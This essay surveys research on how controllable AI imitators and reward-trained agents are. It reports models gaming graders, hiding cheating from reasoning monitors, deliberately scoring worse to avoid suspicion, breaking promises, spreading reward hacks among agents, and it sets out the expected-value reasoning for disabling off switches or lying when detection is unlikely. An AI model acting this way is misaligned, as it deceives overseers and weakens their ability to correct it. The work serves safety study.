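People could try to keep AI systems to task-bound standards and act on the answers themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who proposed the idea of *tool AI* in 2011, gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that agents will outcompete such tools.

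Part of Gwern's argument is economic. If human review takes half the time for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process, so companies will be tempted to drop the review. He also expects agents to be more intelligent, because the methods that learn which actions to take can also learn what to compute, which data to study and which experiments to run.

Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a drug works above some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Finding that threshold to within a milligram would take on the order of a thousand tests if the doses were chosen at random. A system that always tests the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because each test halves the range.

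Choice matters even more when success is rare. A record of a robot arm moving at random would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that could only study it wouldn't learn to grip. An agent can try its best guess, learn from the result and try again. Gwern writes that "a tool AI cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps." Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools, since an agent can always choose not to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

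However, many of the choices Gwern describes don't require a goal over the world. Gwern counts it as an action when a network decides which part of an image to examine or which examples to train on. A system can make such choices well using a task-bound standard, as FunSearch did when it chose which earlier programs to put in its prompt. People can also run the experiments a system recommends, though this is slower. The argument about intelligence is therefore a good reason to let systems choose what to compute and learn, while the economic argument is the main reason to let them act without review. Economic pressure may well determine what companies build, but it doesn't show that discovery requires systems that act without review.

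### What each grade of novelty requires

A model can produce better results than any one of its sources without a goal about the world, a verifier or a reward. The chess models that outplayed their teachers needed only a low sampling temperature and teachers who made different mistakes from one another.

Finding a new combination of known ideas usually requires a standard of success when good combinations are rare. Abreu and colleagues' model joined some facts from different experts without such a standard, but FunSearch could not have found its cap set without a score. FunSearch is also a counterexample to the claim that new combinations require a utility function over states of the world. The proofs of 2026 don't establish that claim, because they show only that reward-trained agents can find very hard combinations, not that other systems can't.

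We have less evidence about new concepts, since no AI result clearly belongs to that grade yet. Some standard seems necessary, because a system that works on its own for years has to decide which ideas to keep. But a fixed score can miss the best idea, as a score based on fit to the evidence might have missed general relativity. The most defensible version of the claim is that such a system needs a lasting sense, probably learned, of which questions are worth pursuing. That is closer to a goal than anything in FunSearch, but it could still be confined to one subject, as a mathematician's taste in problems is. We can't tell from coherence theorems or experiments so far whether it would stay confined as the system became more capable.

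## How controllable an imitator is

A pure imitator has no outcome to bring about, so its training gives it no reason to gather resources or resist being switched off. It should be about as safe as the people it copies. Cohen and Hutter use this idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) to argue that even a very advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction.

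Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be an extremely poor copy of any person, and easy to tell apart from one. Training pushes an imitator towards behaviour that nobody can distinguish from a person's. They conclude that anyone who predicts catastrophe needs to explain carefully how such training could go so wrong.

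The point about control is weaker than the point about extinction. Nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has had the means, so there is no record of what a person would do with them. An imitator that somehow had the means would be in a situation its data doesn't cover, where a good fit to the examples guarantees little. There is better evidence about motives, since many powerful people have been tyrants but very few people want everyone dead, including their own families.

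Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) proved in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability has an upper limit when the imitator acts instead. The imitator starts with no knowledge and can query the demonstrator about what to do, which it needs to do less and less often. Chatbots don't normally query a human demonstrator for the next word, so the guarantee doesn't cover them.

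### Planners inside the predictor

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous anyway. One of them, the *attention director* argument, comes from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky. According to this argument, predicting people well sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and those decisions need a goal, which is accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs its attention will notice this and try to take control.

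Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever changed the computation in progress, and its job ends when the prediction comes out. A model of the world in which its choices affect nothing else fits all its experience, and is simpler than one in which they also affect a computer on Earth. This is true even if the system, in order to predict people, already has a good model of Earth that includes the computer. That model describes what the computer actually does, but a planner also has to work out what would happen if it chose differently, and adding this makes the model more complex.

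This reply works well for ordinary pre-training, where the examples stay the same whatever the network outputs. It is less reassuring about predictions that people will read, since a forecast of a bank run can cause one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's predictions never influenced its training data. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalises the model for taking into account how its predictions affect what happens, and it might learn to make forecasts that come true because it made them.

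Yudkowsky argued more briefly in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person working out how to achieve something must contain a part that can do means-end reasoning. According to the *rational subroutine* argument, this part will discover that the best way to achieve its ends is to gain control over people.

Cohen and Hutter object that a predictor needs only the kind of planning that people do, which is good but a bit lazy. They also point out that a planning routine takes a goal and a list of possible actions with their effects, and returns a plan. The plan might be to get computers manufactured by sending emails and using a bank account. But the computers won't be made unless something sends the emails, and the network doesn't need to send any to predict people.

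*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of a base model simulating motives. In a story the model helped to write, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To complete the story, the model has to represent what David wants, but it doesn't need to want the job.

This reply no longer applies if developers connect the model's output to real email and a real bank account, because then the plan takes effect. Even then, the plan would be one a person might make, so the risk would resemble that of giving a stranger access to those accounts.

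The *deceptive alignment* argument adapts an idea from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A deceptively aligned network has a goal of its own and pursues the training objective only as a means to that goal. An imitator of this kind would contain a planner that detects it is in training. The planner would copy people well so that training did not change its parameters, then act on its own goal after release.

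Cohen and Hutter note that the 2019 paper's examples concern reinforcement learning. They doubt that a planner inside an imitator would come to believe in a world that lasts beyond the next update to the network's parameters, since predicting text doesn't require that belief. They also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. Some part of the network must compute what a person would do, and during training the planner's only useful job is to approve that answer, which takes no computation. The planner's parameters would improve predictions more if they did something else, such as spotting exceptions, so training should gradually repurpose them.

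They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design and is harder to make if the planner and the imitation share parameters. They address that case with an analogy. Suppose a network has learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists behind recordings, and then trains only on pictures. Its ability to recognise artists will fade, but training is finite and may end before the ability is gone.

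Deceptive alignment therefore seems unlikely in a pure imitator, mainly because such a planner wouldn't help the model imitate at any stage. But developers can't rule it out by observing the model's behavior, since a deceptive imitator would pass every test that resembled its training. Marks and colleagues, who think of a chatbot as a character that a language model simulates, leave open whether the model also has some agency of its own.

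The *Cartesian demon* argument puts the planner outside the network. Paul Christiano proposed it in 2016 and considers it possibly correct rather than likely. A good predictor evaluates many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings somewhere are broadcasting the data in case a predictor is simulating them to explain it. These beings would match the human record for a long time, then insert well-timed mistakes that cause people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests.

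These beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth exploiting. Cohen and Hutter reply that the predictor could leave out the beings and suppose that the data came straight from a random world worth exploiting, which fits the data just as well and is a shorter explanation. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit of description halves an explanation's weight, so if it takes 100 bits to describe the beings and their scheme, the explanation that includes them gets less than 10⁻³⁰ times the weight of the shorter one. The argument about these beings also has little force against real networks, because they are far too small to simulate a civilisation in any detail, and small adjustments to their parameters are very unlikely to produce one.

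### A slightly wrong copy of human planning

David Krueger's post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) argues that an ordinary learning error could make an imitator unsafe, even without a hidden schemer. People plan, so a flexible network that favours simple explanations and learns to copy human decisions should end up with something close to human planning. But developers shouldn't expect it to learn exactly the right process. A person may plan only a certain distance ahead, or stop caring about more of something after a point, and the network may learn to plan without these limits. It could then have reasons to gather resources even if the person had no such reasons.

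Suppose an office worker can write 10 reports a day, or spend 5 days getting more computers and then write 15 a day. Over H days, writing from the start produces 10H reports, and getting the computers first produces 15(H − 5), which is larger only if H is more than 15. A worker who plans 10 days ahead compares 100 reports with 75 and starts writing. A copy that plans 100 days ahead compares 1,000 with 1,425 and gets the computers first. When no extra computers are available, the two behave identically.

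Cohen and Hutter answer a stronger version, which they call the *simplicity of optimality* argument. According to this argument, "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "do X as a person would", so the network learns to do X as well as possible, which usually involves taking over the world to make sure X gets done.

They reply that a network has to explain all its data, and nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task, so the data immediately contradict the simpler idea. The network could use human planning in most situations and perfect planning in a few, but that would be a cumbersome explanation of the whole dataset. Training selects explanations by how well they fit the data, so it doesn't matter that the wrong idea is close to the right one.

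This is convincing for a planner that would take over the world, but less so for one that is only slightly wrong. Suppose the evidence so far makes the 10-day and 100-day planners equally likely. The 10-day planner always turns down the chance to get computers, while the 100-day planner takes it 90% of the time. Each time the worker turns down such a chance, the odds in favour of the 10-day planner rise tenfold, so after three refusals they are 1,000 to 1. If the data contain no such chances, the odds stay even.

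In a later discussion, Krueger called the reply a very good argument but was unsure how decisive it is. The reply describes learning as weighing hypotheses, whereas Krueger suspects that neural networks learn partly through sudden insights. A network might discover planning in general and only later learn the limits and shortcuts that people use, which would leave a dangerous period in between. The danger would be small while the network was only predicting recorded text, but greater if developers stopped training during that period and deployed the network.

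Krueger also gives reasons the problem might not arise. A network may lack information the person used, and so learn something quite different from the person's planning. Small errors in the copy may be fairly harmless, and developers could restrict training to kinds of model that don't plan. Krueger was uncertain how much the issue matters.

Human records include many cases where someone could have pursued a little more money or influence, so a network trained on them should learn a good deal about ordinary human ambition. But there is almost nothing in them about a worker who never tires, reads every document in the company and can start a thousand copies of itself. If developers put an imitator in that position, they won't be able to infer from its training examples how far ahead it plans.

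### Playing the part of an AI

In the *character destiny* argument, from a 2022 short story by Gwern, a text predictor starts to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. In such stories the AI takes over and kills everyone, so the model continues that way. Gwern considers this plausible enough to discuss, but not likely.

Cohen and Hutter reply that human text comes from humans on Earth, so there is no reason for the model to favour this interpretation unless the text sets up such a story. Even then, the model would be imitating a human author. An author can write that the AI seized the world's power stations, but can't write a working plan for seizing them, even if the document is connected to the internet.

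The point about human authors is a good answer to fears of a superhuman plan, but many harmful acts don't require brilliance. A character who blackmails someone by email does real harm if the program can send email. Developers also often cast the model as an AI by telling it that it is one at the start of a chatbot's context.

Marks and colleagues give an example of what a model can take from stories about AI. They wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and let the model continue. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, then gave the user an ordinary, helpful answer. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude's later training would encourage this goal, but paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover.

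Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such writing in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with a choice of two actions. One of the two was misaligned, meaning it would help an AI with aims of its own, for example by letting it avoid shutdown.

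| Training text | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Synthetic text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Synthetic text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic text made up about 1% of the training data and covered situations like those in the main questions, but not those in the held-out questions. Choosing at random would give 50%, so a rate of 45% isn't clear evidence of a bad disposition. The differences between models are more informative. Removing text about AI made the models behave better, so what people write about AI probably affects an imitator that plays an AI. But the filter flagged about 9% of the training documents, and removing them may have affected the models in other ways. Choosing between two written options is also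 much easier than carrying out a harmful act.

The effect lasted through further training as a chatbot. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added text about well-behaved AI. Surprisingly, the model trained with added text about misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one after chatbot training.

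When developers train a model further to imitate one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, it can also start behaving harmfully in unrelated conversations. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

Marks and colleagues explain this by what the training examples suggest about whoever wrote them. Someone who slips security flaws into code is more likely to be malicious, so the model becomes more like a malicious person in other ways. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, the same answers no longer suggest malice, and the wider harm disappears. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent.

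In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of these characters in human text. They trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and the models then gave misaligned answers to between 17% and 35% of unrelated questions. They then found internal features that could cause such behaviour. Strengthening one made an otherwise well-behaved model give misaligned answers 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

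However, training the models on those documents did not reliably make them misaligned, whereas training them on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material did. This suggests that whether a model takes on a villain's behaviour depends partly on the form or wording of the examples, not just on their content. The models were already chatbots before the experiment, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models.

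### Asking for more than people can do

If an imitator's behaviour depends on the kind of author its context implies, a request for something new can itself be dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this in *Conditioning Predictive Models* with an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the most likely players of such a game were exceptional humans, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from an AI. As AI improves, a predictor continuing an impressive document will more often infer that an AI is writing it.

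By Bayes' rule, the odds that an AI wrote a text are

$$\frac{P(\text{AI} \mid \text{text})}{P(\text{human} \mid \text{text})} = \frac{P(\text{AI})}{P(\text{human})} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{AI})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{human})}$$

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that a powerful AI wrote a given document. If such an AI is 10 times as likely as a person to produce a competent essay, seeing one raises the odds to 1 to 100. But if the AI is 100,000 times as likely as a person to produce a full solution to a problem no one has solved, seeing that solution raises the odds to 100 to 1 in favour of the AI.

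An AI author could be harmless, but if the model expects powerful AIs to be deceptive, it may write what a deceptive AI would write, such as a persuasive safety plan with a hidden flaw. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who tries hard to do exactly what a malign superintelligence would do, and whose advice nobody should trust. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports Hubinger's related concern that emergent misalignment could get much worse once models start to think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because the training text portrays such AIs so negatively.

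Hubinger and colleagues consider several ways to keep the model predicting people. A user could describe a world in which a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, making powerful AI less likely. But if a superintelligence already existed, it could fake any evidence the user mentions. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to such a superintelligence, describing anything less likely than that risks making the superintelligence the best explanation. Developers could train only on text from before AI could write, as with the historical models, but this excludes much useful data.

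Splitting a problem into many modest requests makes each one safer. But if the risks are independent, more requests raise the chance that at least one draws on a deceptive AI, just as they raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Feeding the answers into later requests is worse, because a year's research appearing overnight is hard to explain without an AI. This counts against iterated amplification, which also trains the model on text that an AI helped to produce.

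Their fallback is to request only what some conceivable group of humans could do. They hope careful conditioning can make requests up to that limit safe, but they consider requests beyond it inherently unsafe. Within this limit, an imitator could still outperform any one of its sources and find many new combinations of ideas.

This danger arises when a user tries to get a new result by describing it to the model. FunSearch avoided this by asking its model only for short functions of the kind programmers write every day, never for a record-breaking cap set. It is also unclear whether language models follow the reasoning as an ideal predictor would. Hubinger and colleagues weakly believed that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. Such a model may respond to an impossible request with a poor imitation of success instead of a superintelligence's plan.

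### Harmful people and many copies

Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is about extinction, but an imitator could do a great deal of damage without causing extinction. Human writing includes fraud, propaganda and instructions for crimes, and an imitation objective rewards predicting these as much as anything else. A capable base model given the first lines of a scam email will continue the scam.

An imitator could also copy people's unwillingness to die. Chatbots already pick up human traits that don't fit their situation. Marks and colleagues describe a Claude model that was running a vending machine business and told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A model that draws on human characters might plead or resist when someone tries to switch it off, even if its survival would serve no long-term plan.

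An imitator that is used often enough will regularly reproduce rare human behaviour. If 1 person in 10,000 would leak a company's secrets in a certain situation, a perfect imitator will do so about 100 times in a million such situations. Replacing people with copies of a model may also remove a check on anyone with bad intentions. A would-be dictator needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse an order. If a prompt persuades one copy to help, it will probably persuade the others too.

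OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, so workforces of this size are already practical. No individual has ever had thousands of tireless assistants with identical dispositions, so the fact that no human has taken over the world is weak evidence about what someone could do with many imitators, even if each copy behaves exactly as a person would.

Cohen and Hutter recommend that regulators treat imitation learners differently from agents that plan over the long term, so that burdensome rules for safer algorithms don't delay restrictions on dangerous ones. This seems reasonable for extinction risk, though rules against misuse would still have to cover both. Few leading systems would qualify for the lighter treatment, because their developers train them on reward after imitation training.

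## How controllable a reward-trained agent is

Training on reward reinforces whatever scores well, including actions no person would have taken. This is how AlphaGo learned to value moves that surprised professionals, and how reward-trained systems learn to score well without doing the intended task.

### The same search finds both

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes mentions PlayFun, a program that plays video games by searching for button presses that raise a score. To avoid losing at Tetris, PlayFun paused the game and left it paused. Researchers call this *specification gaming*, which means meeting the designers' stated measure of success in a way they didn't intend.

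AlphaGo found move 37 by a process similar to PlayFun's. Both programs tried out possible actions, estimated where they would lead, and chose one that scored well. Both arrived at something human players hardly ever do. AlphaGo's score measured winning, which is what its designers wanted. PlayFun's designer presumably wanted good play, but a paused game scored better than a lost one. Nothing in the search separates a brilliant move from a loophole, because the score is its only information about what people want.

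Blocking the bad surprises without losing the good ones is hard. A programmer can disable the pause button, but only after realising that it is a problem. A rule against anything people rarely do would have stopped PlayFun from pausing, but also ruled out move 37. Human review works better, since people can often recognise a loophole. But the reviewer has to understand the solution and see it before it does any damage, which is easy with a paused game and much harder with an agent that is trading shares or sending emails.

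In language models the usual problem is *reward hacking*, which means earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current models routinely do to score well, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into their code and playing down problems in their work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a more elaborate case. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code that would reveal information about the secret tests inside its intermediate submissions. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

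### Why most goals favour survival and resources

An agent usually can't finish its task after someone switches it off, and money, computers and influence help with almost any task. Staying in operation and gaining resources are therefore *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help with something else. Byrnes points out that an AI could probably do better at whatever it was trying to do by sending out a copy of itself to spread across the internet and gather resources, if that were feasible.

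Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of finishing a proof if nobody interrupts it, and a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, it finishes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it tries to disable the switch, and people are sure to shut it down if the attempt fails, it finishes with probability 0.9q, where q is the chance that the attempt works. Disabling the switch is better only if q is above 0.9. A weak agent with this goal will therefore leave the switch alone, but this is poor evidence about how a strong agent will behave, because a strong agent with the same goal will disable the switch.

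The argument depends on several assumptions. The agent must have a goal about the world, rather than a standard that applies only within its task, and the goal must extend past the time when someone might switch it off. The agent must also know about the switch and have some way to affect it. Nothing else the agent values can outweigh the benefit of disabling the switch. If the agent's aversion to disabling switches counts for 0.2 on the same scale, even an attempt that was certain to work would be worth only 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the agent would leave the switch alone.

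Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote about this, divides an agent's motives in a similar way. He asks how satisfied the agent is with its best harmless option, how much it wants the power it could gain, how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failure, and how averse it is to the methods it would have to use. Developers can try to influence all four. But an agent may get around its aversions by looking for the nearest method they don't cover. For example, an agent that won't disable its off switch may persuade people never to use it.

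### From "don't lie" to "don't get caught"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes raises a more basic doubt about aversions. He argues that algorithms designed to maximise an objective by any available means turn mild aims into ruthless ones. An aim for someone to be happy becomes an aim to maximise the probability that they are happy, which might involve drugging them by force. Similarly, the aversion "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

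A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that in training honesty earns 0 points, an undetected lie earns 1, and a detected lie costs 9. If the grader detects a share d of the lies, the average reward for lying is

$$(1 - d) - 9d = 1 - 10d$$

Lying has a higher expected reward than honesty whenever the chance of detection is below 10%. With a 99-point penalty for a detected lie, that threshold falls to 1%, but no penalty removes the incentive to lie where the grader never detects lies.

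Real models have shown this pattern. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, describes an experiment in which Baker and colleagues used a monitor to read coding agents' written reasoning and detect cheating. When they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, agents under strong optimisation kept cheating but concealed their intention when writing out their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

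These cases don't show that every aversion turns into an aversion to detection. If the grader catches every lie, a model averse to lying earns as much reward as one averse only to being caught, so the reward alone doesn't favour either. Which aversion develops may depend on the model's habits before reward training. Byrnes's argument is mainly about a future kind of AI that would learn from reward without first imitating people. Byrnes agrees that most of today's language models aren't ruthless, and attributes this to the human text they were first trained on.

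### Following the grader

A model might do what its developers want, or it might do what it expects its grader to reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so developers can't tell from good behaviour in training which kind they have. Højmark and colleagues call the second kind a *reward-seeker*, and tested for it by changing what models believed about their graders.

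One experiment trained each of two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain style of code and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

The documents had to state both authorities' preferences, because models inferred one authority's preferences from the other's. For example, one model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that EU law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. When the documents stated both preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short programming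 tasks.

Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. When the conflict was between other authorities, the results changed comparatively little during training.

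In another test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise it had made to a supervisor. The documents described either a grader that rewarded completing the task and a leadership that preferred honesty, or the reverse. Each figure below comes from about 300 trials.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
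|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version broke its promise at about the same rate, near 87%, before it learned anything from the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty then made it keep its promise 91% of the time. In a sense this version is easy to control, since its honesty depends heavily on what it believes about the grader. But developers also need a model to be honest when it expects no grader, or when the grader can't detect a lie.

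Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. When gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, learned to exploit coding tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

OpenAI never released these versions of o3, and most of the evidence comes from coding, so these results don't show how a finished chatbot would behave in ordinary conversation. A model can also recognise that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 treated one conflict between users and a grader as a test and wrote the code that users would prefer. A reward-seeker might do the same if it thought the testers wanted that answer.

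### How cheating spreads

Vaid found that agents also pick up reward hacking from one another. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent could either submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

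Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Cheating was also more common among single agents when Vaid told them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 agents that weren't told this and worked in teams with no earlier submissions.

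Catching cheats did not reliably prevent more cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record still cheated. Even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass the test. Warnings from honest agents were more effective. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one warning and 2 after two. But once a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

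Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one agent that always cheated. Agents could see the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where nobody gave warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. This matters for efforts like OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, in which thousands of agents exchanged messages.

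The habit didn't always last. All 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rules on the next problem. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no earlier work on their first problem. The model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

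It is not clear how much of this comes from training on reward. Vaid notes that people also break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. A model could have learned this from human text. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The results do show that a developer can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing each agent alone.

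### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and others at Apollo Research, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for how traits become more or less common during reward training. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

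The basic idea is familiar from evolutionary biology. Let z measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let r be its reward. In the simplest case, a training step of size η changes the average of the trait by

$$\Delta \bar z = \eta \, \mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

Reward training makes a trait more common if answers that show it tend to score higher, even if the trait itself isn't rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this rule, a form of the Price equation, to reinforcement learning. In a toy simulation where reward depended only on the quality of an action, a trait that tended to accompany high-quality actions still became more common.

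To apply the rule to reward-seeking, let p be the share of answers in which the model reasons about its grader. Suppose these answers earn S on average and the others earn L. The covariance is then p(1 − p)(S − L), so with time in suitable units

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1 - p)(S - L)$$

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same question, starts from similar dynamics and adds the assumptions that both kinds of answer improve with practice and that practice on one task helps with others.

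Suppose a model seeks reward by reasoning about its grader in 1 answer in 1,000, and that this adds 0.1 to its score on any task for the first 20 rounds of training, after which it has learned task-specific methods that work just as well. If the model trains for 80 rounds on one task, reward-seeking helps for only 20 of them and ends up in 0.7% of answers. If it trains for 20 rounds on each of four tasks, reward-seeking helps for all 80 rounds and ends up in 75% of answers. Both cases use the same amount of compute, but the second calculation assumes that reward-seeking carries over completely to new tasks and that the task-specific methods don't carry over at all.

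The result depends heavily on such assumptions. *Physics of RL* finds that reward-seeking increases as training tasks become more varied, if it starts with an average advantage and carries over to new tasks at least as well as other skills do. A commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over well, but using it isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should therefore favour general skills of all kinds, including those developers want. The trend in o3 is consistent with the prediction, but Højmark and colleagues didn't vary the range of tasks, so they can't show that variety caused it.

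### Whether a human-like character survives

The equation also implies that a habit with p equal to 0 can't spread, however well it would score. Reward training therefore depends on what a model already tends to do, which for language models comes largely from human text. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores this dependence, including how habits that are already common tend to gain the most.

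Byrnes illustrates how much human text matters with guessed figures for a difficult proof. A network with random weights might produce the proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a base model 0.1% of the time, and a model fully trained on reward 30% of the time. On these figures, imitation raises the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷, and reward training raises it by a further factor of 300. If so, reward training would mostly select among patterns that came from people, and a good character could survive along with the skills.

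*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical essay, gives an example of how such a character could restrain a search. A robot is making coffee and a baby is in its way. The essay suggests that a model with a friendly character would be unlikely to think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the plan if it did. The character affects both which options the model considers and which one it chooses.

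According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, to test how much bad reward training a character can withstand. The model often cheated on graded work. But it was no worse than the ordinary version on ethical tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. The researchers could get it to do such things only by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible.

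So Claude kept its character, but that character stopped guiding its behaviour when Claude had reason to think it was being scored. This is a serious weakness, because an agent doing useful work will often be in that situation.

In other models, the damage has spread further. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The researchers then rewarded models for cheating on coding problems with incorrect tests, and concluded that the documents did not protect the models against wider misalignment.

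Training that rewards good conduct can also improve a model's character. OpenAI researchers added a small amount of training that used realistic conversations and rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking, and later harmful training eroded the new traits less. These results are encouraging, but a reward-seeker that could tell what the benchmarks measured would also score well.

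Developers can also try to strengthen a model's values before reward training. In a study led by Chloe Li, researchers first trained the model Qwen3-32B on documents explaining the values behind its intended behaviour. Its rate of harmful actions in scenarios such as an impending shutdown fell from 54% to 7%. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* reports that the researchers have not tested whether the improvement lasts through reinforcement learning.

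The argument that a model's good character will fade is that reward training keeps changing the model while the human text it learned from stays the same. Byrnes suspects that each gain in ability from training for competence erodes some of the good character, and is unsure whether better methods could prevent this entirely. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* adds that human text contains no real example of a kind superintelligence. A model that became one would have to extend its character to questions that no person has ever considered, after being shaped by millions of programming and mathematics problems instead of anything like a human life. Commenters replied that traits strengthened by training along the way should mostly persist, and that people who became superintelligent would have no example to follow either.

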